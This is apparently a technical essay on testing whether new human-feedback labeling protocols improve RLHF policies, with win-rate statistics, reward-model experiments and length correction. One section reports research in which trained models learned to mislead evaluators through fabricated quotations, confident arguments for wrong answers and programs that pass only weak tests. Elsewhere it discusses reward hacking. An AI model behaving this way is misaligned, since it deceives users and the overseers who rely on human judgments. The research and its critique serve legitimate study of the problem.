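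All the training labels came from an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the human judges can't have been repeating their own mistakes. But the training labels and the evaluation used the same form of question. People may weigh an answer's qualities differently when they see it beside another one. In one of the paper's examples, raters marked down a long, dense answer for ignoring the instructions, but most people who compared it with a dull alternative preferred it.

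The evidence for this effect among human judges is fairly weak. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two policies' win rates has a standard error of roughly 3. The 5.9-point lead for choices in the first column is about twice that error, while the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the second is well within noise. To show that the form of evaluation matters, the two leads have to differ. Because they go in opposite directions, they differ by 6.6 points, with a standard error of around 4 if the judgments are independent. Using the same prompts throughout may make the true error smaller, but noise between training runs could add to it.

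The two sets of training labels also differed in size, with 24,600 ratings and 46,500 choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model called a tie in 47.1% of the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues analyzed, and the training method for choices discarded ties. If that share holds for the full set, about 24,600 choices remained, roughly the same as the number of ratings. The choices still cost $600 to collect, compared with $150 for the ratings.

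The reward models also used different losses, with a squared-error loss on each score for ratings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss for choices. Bansal and colleagues addressed this difference and other doubts in further experiments. The table shows the lead of the policy trained on choices over the policy trained on ratings, so a negative number means the policy trained on ratings did better.

| Experiment | Evaluated by choices | Evaluated by ratings |
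|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, human judges | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Policy fine-tuned on the selected responses | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large as the reward model | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large, ratings converted into choices | +2.3 | −4.0 |

To remove the difference in losses, both reward models in the last row were trained on choice labels with the same loss. In all four rows, each form of evaluation favored the policy whose training labels came from the same question. A breakdown of the original setup by prompt source, covering three of the four sources, showed the same pattern.

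The four rows aren't independent confirmations, however, because they use the same 553 prompts and the last two share the same choice-trained policy. More importantly, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the follow-up experiments and also supplied the training labels. Those experiments are good evidence that a policy gains an advantage when the same model labels its training data and judges its outputs, answering the same question both times. Only the first row provides evidence about human judges, and it is inconclusive.

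The developer can still use this design by having each policy judged under each protocol, just as he tested each reward model on each set of labels. If the fact-checking policy wins under both protocols, the result can't simply be due to judges favoring policies trained on their own protocol. A split result would again leave open which protocol is right.

### Approval and correctness

In tasks with checked answers, researchers can tell whether a policy has become more correct or just more convincing. The formula for win rates also gives the approval rate for single answers if w is now the share of answers that are correct, u the share of correct answers that people reject, and v the share of wrong answers that people accept. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and people reject 30% of those. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 65%, approval rises from 55%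 to 67.5%, even though the share of correct answers stays the same.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported changes much like these in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

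For 250 questions per task, new evaluators then judged answers produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They didn't know which model had produced the output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Source of the reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
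| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

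The evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the question-answering task in both conditions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's programs often passed those tests but failed the full set. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made errors harder to find by reading. On the question-answering task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated quotations.

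Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Correctness rose, while the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than before. They concluded that the flawed reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses.

The training setup casts serious doubt on that conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs. They report that training cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. On those examples, a model has little to gain from trying to find the right answer, but it can still earn reward by arguing well.

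The critique reran the setting based on Chatbot Arena preferences. With a newer language model and a few changes to make the setup more realistic, the misleading behavior disappeared, though the model learned little that was useful. With two bugs also fixed, training appeared to improve correctness greatly, the opposite of the original result. The critique didn't rerun the other two settings, and it doesn't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

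The original human judgments still show that a policy can win more approval without becoming more correct, and that paid evaluators who are trying hard can fail to notice. They don't show how often this happens when training is done competently. The rerun also gives developers a reason not to blame the labels too quickly. Both setups used general user preferences, but one produced a misleading policy and the other a more correct one, so the gap between approval and correctness must have depended heavily on something other than the labeling protocol.

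### AI judges and length correction

Developers often replace human judges with a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This is much cheaper. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents for each GPT-3.5-Turbo comparison and about 17 cents for each human judgment.

As with AI-labeled benchmarks, an AI judge can make the test circular if it labeled the training data or advised the raters who did. It may also have learned its standards from human preference data collected under a protocol much like the one being tested, even if it is a different company's model.

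Bansal and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices with the majority verdict of three people and found 60.5% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. A fourth person agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time. The model was therefore nearly as good a substitute for a human rater as another person, but if human raters are poor judges of the target, this agreement is not a reason to use the model.

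A common precaution is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie if the model's answer changed. This controls for a bias toward whichever response comes first, but not for a bias toward longer or more confident responses, because changing the order doesn't change a response's length or confidence.

In their data, neither people nor GPT-3.5-Turbo favored longer responses. The responses people preferred averaged 49.5 words, the same as those they rejected, and the responses GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred were slightly shorter than those it rejected. But all the responses came from one small model with a low length limit, and the researchers warned against concluding that people don't like longer answers in general. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also far behind current judges. Later evidence from reward models, which developers can also use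 as judges, suggests that style can sway them. Skywork's 2025 reward model, for instance, did far worse on RM-Bench when style favored the incorrect response.

If the developer suspects that a judge likes length, he can estimate how much length contributes and subtract it. A simple model is

P(judge prefers the new policy's response) = σ(θ + γΔ),

where Δ is how much longer the new policy's response is, γ is the effect of each unit of length on the judge, and θ is the new policy's advantage when lengths are equal. The developer fits θ and γ to the judge's choices and reports σ(θ) as the corrected win rate.

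The correction could reverse the result for the fact-checking protocol. Suppose its policy gives shorter answers and wins 45% of comparisons, a log-odds of −0.20. If the shorter length lowers the log-odds by 0.40, then θ is 0.20 and the corrected win rate is 55%. Without the correction, the developer would reject the protocol because its policy no longer pads its answers.

Correcting for length with a fitted curve works only if some of the new policy's responses are about as long as the old policy's. If they are always much shorter, the curve's estimate of what the judge would do at equal length is a guess. Stiennon and colleagues kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) so that the lengths would overlap with those of their trained policies' summaries.

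Correcting for length can also remove a real improvement. The summaries from their trained policies were longer and, according to the labelers, covered more of the important information. If a longer summary is better because it mentions something the reader needs, comparing it only with equally long summaries understates the gain. The developer can't tell from the judge's choices alone whether the extra words were useful or padding.

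A length correction also doesn't affect other features that mislead the judge. A confident answer with the wrong year can be as short as a cautious one with the right year. The developer can add terms for headings, lists or an assertive tone, but each term may also remove something users value, and he can only correct for features he has thought of. The length-corrected win rate is worth reporting beside the raw one, especially if the two policies' answers differ greatly in length, but it still reflects the judge's other biases and so isn't an independent standard.

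### When approval is the target

The best defense of human approval as a test is that many products are supposed to please their users. If the target is what users prefer, then a preference for friendly or confident answers isn't an error, a policy that wins more approval is better by definition, and a developer who overrules the judges is substituting his own taste. Stiennon and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They thought their own judgment was a fair standard for summaries, but probably not for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they wanted the people affected to help define good behavior and to work as labelers.

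The argument is convincing when the judges can see everything that matters to them. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to continue stories in a positive and happy way. Readers know whether a passage feels happy, and nothing they learn later will show that they were wrong. Judges preferred this model to one trained against an automatic sentiment classifier in 77% of cases. This is good evidence that the model succeeded at the task, even though the judges and labelers followed the same instructions.

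Judging a policy by which answers people prefer fails when users care about something the judges can't see. Someone who asks when a bridge opened presumably wants the right year. He may pick the confident answer and change his mind when he learns that the year is wrong, so his first choice didn't record what he wanted. The developer can test for this by telling some judges the correct answer after they choose and asking them to choose again. If many of them switch, their initial approval is a poor measure even of their own preferences. The same problem arises with code, since a user who approves a program after two successful tests still wants it to pass a third.

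Hired raters' approval is also further from user preference than users' own approval is. Hired raters read prompts they didn't write, and they may have reasons to value speed that users don't share, as the labelers who checked for copying probably had. They may also differ from users in other ways. In an optional survey, Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers were more likely to be White and American. Asking users to judge answers to their own questions solves these problems, but people usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether the response is correct.

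The form of the question matters even for genuine users. Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings into preferences, and these matched other people's direct choices in only 40.6% of cases, partly because many ratings were tied. A developer who targets user preference therefore still has to decide whether to measure it by ratings or by choices. Most people who use a chatbot see one answer at a time, so rating a single response may resemble their experience more closely than choosing between two. When the human judges rated single responses, they found almost no difference between the policy trained on ratings and the one trained on choices.

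## Causes of policy quality other than the labels

Even if the developer could measure a policy's quality perfectly, with no bias from judges who prefer confident prose, a better policy wouldn't prove that its labels were better. The labels affect the policy through a reward model and a training run, and either one can fail to make use of good labels or compensate for flawed ones.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran training experiments that show both outcomes. They trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. In most of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25.

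| Reward model built on | Labels | RewardBench 2 score | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu preference data | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu preference data | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu preference data with flipped preferences | 42.0 | 56.4 |

The top two reward models learned from the same labels, but their policies scored three points apart. The bottom reward model learned from labels that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and its policy did as well as the policy trained with a Llama reward model that learned from intact labels.

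### Reward errors that harm, help or make no difference

A reward model's mistakes don't all affect training in the same way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by their effect on policy gradient methods, which include PPO. These methods sample responses from the current policy, then make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below.

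In the simplest version of their model, the policy stores a separate number, called a logit, for each response, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. If π(y) is the current probability of response y, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward, the logit changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V).

A reward-model error is harmful if it gives a bad response a higher reward than the best one, because the policy then learns to produce the bad response. This is called reward hacking. A middling reward for a bad response can also do harm if the response is common and the reward is above average, because the policy may produce it more and more often for a long time before moving on to something better.

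Other errors do little harm. If a response's reward is wrong but still below the policy's average, the policy generally abandons the response, so it hardly matters whether an answer with the wrong year scores −1 or −3. The exception is an error that puts the best response below the average, because the policy needs to find that response. An error also makes little difference if the policy almost never gives the response, because π(y), the response's probability, multiplies the change. The proof of this covers a fixed length of training, and the response has to be rarer for longer training, so the proof gives little reassurance about the heavy optimization that produces overoptimization.

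Surprisingly, some reward errors can improve the policy. If a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, giving the mediocre response too low a reward can stop it from crowding out the best one.

### A mediocre answer that holds up training

Suppose the policy answers the question about the bridge with the exact year 5% of the time, the right decade 50% of the time and a wrong year 45% of the time. The true values of these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1. The old protocol's raters treat the vague answer (the decade) as a failure, so the reward model learns to score it −1. The new raters have a search tool and can see that the decade is right, so the new reward model learns to give that answer its true value of 0.8.

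| Answer | Initial probability | Old reward | Change in logit | New reward | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact year | 5% | 1 | +0.095 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Right decade | 50% | −1 | −0.05 | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Wrong year | 45% | −1 | −0.045 | −1 | −0.45 |

Under the new rewards, the policy's average reward is 0, and the logit for the decade rises eight times as fast as the logit for the exact year because the policy gives the decade ten times as often. Under the old rewards, the average is −0.9, and only the exact year has a reward above it.

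The next table shows results from the same equations at different points in training. Time is the number of updates multiplied by their size, and quality is the average true value of the policy's answers.

| Time | Exact year, old labels | Quality, old labels | Exact year, new labels | Quality, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.08 | 3% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.74 | 2% | 0.74 |
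| 20 | 97% | 0.96 | 2% | 0.77 |

The new, better labels produce the better policy up to time 10 and the worse one after that. The policy takes until about time 8 to give the exact year half the time with the old labels, and until after time 500 with the new ones. Both policies would eventually learn the exact year, but a developer with a limited training budget would see only the difference between them.

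Shang and colleagues simulated nearly the same case, with several bad responses instead of one, and found that the delay grew as the best response became rarer. They also proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long. The proof assumes a single prompt, a separate logit for each response, and very small updates that are calculated exactly, whereas real training estimates updates from sampled responses.

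The assumption that each response has its own separate logit is the least realistic of these. In a language model, making one response more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. The researchers show that a mediocre response need not cause a delay if it resembles the best response in the features the policy uses, but can block progress permanently if the two are opposed in those features. An answer with the right decade shares most of its wording with one that gives the exact year, so learning the first might well help the model learn the second.

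The effect also appeared in small language models that had to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. But with some other pairs of constraints, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### How well accuracy predicted policy quality

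Shang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of ordinary training. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 public reward models, and treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. It both labeled the pairs used to measure accuracy and judged the trained policies, so the test labels matched the target exactly. Even so, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the policy was below 0.4 for every language model, and negative in some cases.

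For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the most accurate reward model ranked 86.4% of pairs correctly but produced the sixth-largest improvement, while the least accurate, at 77.8%, produced the second largest. The narrow range of accuracies partly explains the weak correlation between accuracy and improvement, since a reward model with accuracy near chance would presumably have done much worse.

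The researchers then tried a harm-aware version of accuracy. It does not penalize a reward model for ranking a worse response above a better one if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training would usually make that response less likely anyway. They estimated the average from ten sampled responses to each prompt.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did. For the same Llama model, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.29, compared with 0.14. With only 13 reward models, chance alone produces correlations of that size, so the evidence for the new measure comes from similar results with other language models, a second dataset and a different stand-in for the truth. Giving more weight to response pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently improve the predictions.

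Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse guide to policy improvement, with negative correlations. The most accurate reward model on the benchmark, at 73.9%, tied for the tenth-largest improvement in the Llama policy, while the least accurate, at 38.7%, produced the second-largest. The likely cause is that the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training. Its labels can't be responsible, because ArmoRM had relabeled its responses too.

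*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Matching the benchmark more closely to the intended use may help. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses in which only one meets a particular user's criteria, and judges policies by the same kind of criteria. It reports a higher correlation with policy quality than earlier benchmarks. But if those criteria misstate what users want, the benchmark and the policy evaluation will share the error.

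### Score gaps, starting policies and algorithms

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* This is the variance of a reward model's scores for a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, training is slow, however accurate the ranking. They prove that the time needed for a fixed gain in quality grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time about tenfold.

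The test used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. Some reward models were trained on pairs of the policy's own responses, others on responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and others on a mixture. For comparison, the test also included a version of ArmoRM's scores compressed into a narrower range, with their order unchanged.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
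|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, one learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did, but the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass through the prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to demonstrate the effect.

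The top two rows matter most for a protocol comparison. ArmoRM labeled both training sets without error, so the reward models differed only because the labeled responses differed. The reward model that scored 13 points higher on UltraFeedback was less accurate on the responses it would score in policy training, and Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained worse policies. A developer who introduces a fact-checking step will often apply it to new responses from the latest policy. The new reward model may then train a better policy because of the new responses, even if the search tool had no effect.

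The effect of a reward model also depends on the starting policy. Of the 13 reward models in the experiments by Shang and colleagues, internlm2-1_8b-reward improved the OLMo language model the most, and an AI judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version in 62.8% of comparisons. The same reward model made the 1-billion-parameter Llama model much worse, and the judge preferred the trained policy in only 0.9% of comparisons. If the two labeling protocols start from different policies, or if the developer tests only one starting policy, the result may be weak evidence about the labels.

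The model that the reward model is built on also affects policy quality. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, nine reward models built on Tulu models and trained on intact labels for matching prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but all their policies finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2, from 69.4 to 72.9, but their policies finished lower, between 54.5 and 56.4. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The researchers recommend building the reward model on a model from the policy's own lineage, though three reward models from one other lineage are limited evidence for a general rule.

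With best-of-16 sampling, the order was reversed. The Llama-based reward models achieved 54.7 to 56.4 on a similar set of tasks, and the nine Tulu-based ones achieved 48.0 to 53.8. This may be partly because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but not always for reinforcement learning with a limited training budget.

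The KL budget can also determine which reward model yields the better policy. In the Pythia experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true quality with less KL divergence, even when they took longer. Comparing policies after equal numbers of updates therefore tends to favor reward models with large score gaps, while comparing them at equal KL divergence tends to favor accurate ones.

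More consistent labels can also weaken the effect of a KL penalty by widening the gap between reward scores. In the earlier invented example, protocol A's consistent preference for length led to a score gap of 2.20, while protocol B's more accurate but noisier labels led to a gap of 1.10. At the same penalty weight, doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the weight. The developer can remove this difference by rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread before training the policies.

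### Costs, filters and loss functions

Checking facts takes time, so the new protocol produces fewer labels for the same money. Raters in the two rounds by Jain and colleagues produced 25.2 and 14.2 ratings an hour. If fact-checking slowed raters from the higher rate to the lower one, the developer would get 56% as many labels from the same rater hours.

The new labels would have to be considerably more accurate to make up for this. The number of pairs needed to overcome random errors is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. If the old labels are right 75% of the time, the new ones break even when

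1 − 2ε = 0.50 × √(25.2/14.2) = 0.67,

which means an accuracy of about 83%. An improvement from 75% to 80% would be a real gain in label quality, yet it could still produce a worse policy. The calculation is too harsh on the new protocol if the old labels' errors favor long or confident responses, since collecting more of those labels doesn't remove the bias.

The number of labels can matter even in large datasets. Malik and colleagues found that reward models were worse when trained on only part of their two preference datasets, which held 270,000 and 80,000 pairs. The developer should compare the protocols twice, once with equal numbers of labels to test label quality and once with equal budgets to test value for money. Bansal and colleagues collected nearly twice as many choices as ratings, so a comparison like theirs needs at least a check that the numbers of usable choices and ratings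 were similar.

A protocol can also change which prompts stay in the dataset. Suppose the fact-checkers skip any pair they can't settle in ten minutes. The remaining prompts will have answers that are easy to look up, so the reward model will be trained on few obscure questions. It may be more accurate on the remaining prompts and still be worse for training a policy that has to answer all kinds of questions.

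Malik and colleagues report that two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data scored 65.6 and 66.7 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them on Tulu prompts reached only 58.5 and 57.0. Adding the Tulu preference data brought the policy results back to about 60. The researchers attribute the lower results to the difference between the Skywork and Tulu prompts, which is plausible, but the two datasets also had different labels and sizes.

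Filtering can also make a protocol look better than it is. If dropping the obscure questions improves the policy, the developer might credit the search tool for a gain he could have gotten by dropping the same questions from the old data. To separate the two effects, he can train a third policy on the old labels for only the pairs that the fact-checkers kept. Comparing it with the policy trained on all the old labels shows the effect of the filter, and comparing it with the policy trained on the new labels shows the effect of the labels.

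New labels often come with a new loss function. If raters start to record how much better a response is, the developer will probably use a loss that takes this into account. Earlier comparisons of ratings and preferences showed that the loss can change a reward model's benchmark score. The squeezed ArmoRM scores also show that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still train policies at different speeds. A new loss can change the gaps between scores without changing the ranking, and rescaling won't fully correct this if some gaps shrink more than others. The safest check is to reduce the new labels to the old format and train on them with the old loss.

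### Noise from comparisons and training runs

Even perfect verdicts on individual responses leave sampling error, because the developer can test only some prompts. Suppose the new policy would win 52% of comparisons over all the prompts that users might send. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

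independent comparisons. The number falls quickly for larger differences.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

With 500 prompts, a common number in the studies described here, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of about 56%. Asking three judges about each prompt doesn't triple the sample, because their verdicts on the same pair of responses are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the developer needs about 9,800 verdicts, spread over nearly 3,300 prompts, to have the same chance of detecting a win rate of 52%.

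The calculation treats the two policies as fixed, but the developer wants to know about the protocols, and training again on the same labels would produce slightly different policies. In Malik and colleagues' tables, two reward models with the same starting model, labels, learning rate and number of training passes led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Another such pair led to policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8. The 0.8-point difference in the first pair is two-thirds of the range of policy scores for the nine Tulu-based reward models, so most of the ranking within that group could be noise.

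Shang and colleagues ran each combination of reward model and policy three times and found that the variation depended heavily on the prompts. With UltraFeedback prompts, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved by about 0.35 to 0.46 under 12 of the reward models, with standard deviations between runs of 0.004 to 0.015. With prompts from another dataset, WildChat-IF, the improvements were 0.30 to 0.39 and the standard deviations 0.033 to 0.064. (The remaining reward model was the one that ruined this policy.)

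With a standard deviation of 0.05 and three runs for each reward model, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/3), or about 0.04. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.11. The best and worst of the 12 reward models were 0.09 apart, so three runs were too few to separate even those two reliably. If the results of runs with the same random seed rise and fall together, comparing those runs in pairs would reduce the standard error.

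Some training setups are far less stable. In one of the experiments with two writing constraints, the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. The results varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU calculations can differ slightly between runs. A developer who ran each protocol once in such a setup could see one succeed completely and another fail completely, even if their labels were identical.

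Adding test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the win rate varies with a standard deviation of two points when the whole comparison is repeated with a new training run for each protocol. To detect a true win rate of 52%, the developer needs at least eight pairs of runs, even with unlimited prompts. The real variation may be larger than these experiments suggest, because they repeated only the policy's training. Testing a new protocol also involves a new reward model and a particular sample of raters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing only a reward model's pretraining seed often changed which response it chose.

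### What a null result means

If the developer compares the two policies on 500 prompts and each wins half the time, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 45.6% to 54.4%, before accounting for variation between training runs. The new protocol could therefore have produced a noticeably better or worse policy. The 0.4-point gain from raw labeling in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment is uncertain in the same way.

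A larger experiment would narrow the interval, but policies of equal quality still wouldn't imply labels of equal quality. Greater accuracy may have compensated for having fewer labels. Or the policy may have gained all it could from this kind of training, as seems to have happened with the policies trained using the nine Tulu-based reward models. Those reward models' benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points, but the policies' scores differed by only 1.2 points.

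To interpret a null result, the developer needs to know what his experiment can detect. He can train another policy on labels he has deliberately made worse, for instance by changing a tenth of them to favor the longer response. If this policy is no worse than the others, the experiment cannot detect that much bias, and its null result is no evidence that the fact-checking step failed.

Malik and colleagues included controls of this kind. They trained two more reward models on flipped preferences, which scored 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. The resulting policies scored 54.2 and 38.0, below the usual 60. This shows that their setup could detect severe damage to the labels, but it doesn't establish that the setup could distinguish an adequate protocol from a good one.

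If the controls work and the interval is narrow, the developer can conclude that switching protocols makes little difference to the policy with this training method, starting policy and budget. That may be a good reason not to pay for the search tool, but it doesn't imply that the old labels were just as accurate. The better labels might still improve the policy with another reward model or a longer training run.

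## Comparing two protocols against an independent standard

A developer who wants to know whether fact-checking improved the labels can score both protocols' labels against an independent standard before training anything. The reward model, optimizer and starting policy then don't affect the comparison. The result still depends on the standard, because any error it shares with one protocol counts in that protocol's favor.

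The choice of standard can change the result of a comparison. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants read medical images with and without AI help. The help appeared to improve accuracy strongly when measured against the dataset's original labels, but the effect was smaller and less consistent against an independent radiologist standard. Participants' unaided answers matched the original labels 60% of the time and the independent standard about 79% of the time.

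The 79% overstates how well they did, because always giving the more common answer would score 77.8% on the images the independent standard covered. Balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, rose from 76.4% to 81.0% with AI help. An AI aid that had learned the original labels' mistakes would produce this kind of discrepancy, since participants who followed it would match those labels more often without reading the images any better.

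### Where a standard can come from

Some questions have answers that a program or one careful person can check, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks with thorough tests and the opening dates of bridges. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes this distinction for people who label AI transcripts, who can measure the number of messages directly but need several raters to judge tone or harmfulness. These checks don't cover everything raters have to judge. A protocol that helps raters spot a wrong year may not help them judge advice on a difficult letter, and the developer can't check that advice in the same way.

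Experts who have more time and evidence than the raters can check more claims. Their labels are easier to collect for single sentences than for whole responses, which is why Jain and colleagues used sentences. But experts may use the same search engine as the raters and be misled by the same inaccurate page.

The people who set the reference standard may also see the output of the aid being tested. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos, first alone and then after seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. A researcher set the reference scores after reviewing the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI's commentary. Because the AI had influenced these scores, the study also used an average of the blind ratings, leaving out the highest and lowest. This average favors the unaided ratings because it is calculated from them, so an improvement measured against it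 would be more convincing.

Quality control can also make the standard less independent. The main rater for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) went back over her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI raters. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it misses errors she shares with the AI raters, so revisions tend to bring her ratings closer to theirs. Rechecking a random sample of agreements as well would help. The raters also weren't told who had written each argument, but they could often recognize AI writing.

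Findeis and colleagues tested raters with planted errors, which need no verdict because the developer knows which response he altered. *EduPanel* instead planted errors in the AI's advice, changing some of its scores by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. A swapped date can contradict the next sentence, whereas a model that gets a date wrong often writes the rest of the paragraph to fit. Raters could therefore get better at catching planted errors without catching more real ones.

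Pairs matched on length and style show how raters choose when they can't use either as a shortcut, but they can't show whether raters favor longer responses. Measuring that bias requires a set in which the longer response is right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half. In the invented length example, protocol A's raters would be right on 90% of the pairs where the longer response is right and 10% of the pairs where it is wrong, or 50% overall, while protocol B's would be right on 75% of both. A balanced set exposes the bias clearly, but it covers only biases the developer has thought of, and 50% isn't protocol A's accuracy on ordinary prompts.

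When nobody can check individual answers, a known difference between two models may serve instead. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who compare two responses to their own questions. The platform can't slip in test questions, so they propose drawing the responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If an attentive user would prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

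1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where η is 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for someone who always pays attention. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1, so the researchers need outside information about μ. They suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen samples. The method catches carelessness but not bias. Someone who always picks the more confident response will look attentive if the stronger model also writes more confidently.

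Finally, researchers can invent a task, define its reward, and calculate the correct labels from that reward. However, the task may have little in common with judging a chatbot's answers.

### Scoring AI help directly

Direct scoring lets a researcher see when an aid helps and when it harms, whereas a policy's win rate would combine both effects into one number. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the AI fact-checker had judged a sentence correctly. When it had, raters who saw its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it hadn't, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong.

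Their study also shows why protocols should be run at the same time. The researchers used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of raters elsewhere. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the search results and quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the unaided votes came from the first round, and the aided votes from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. Unaided raters in the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. Practice may account for some of the two-point gain, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

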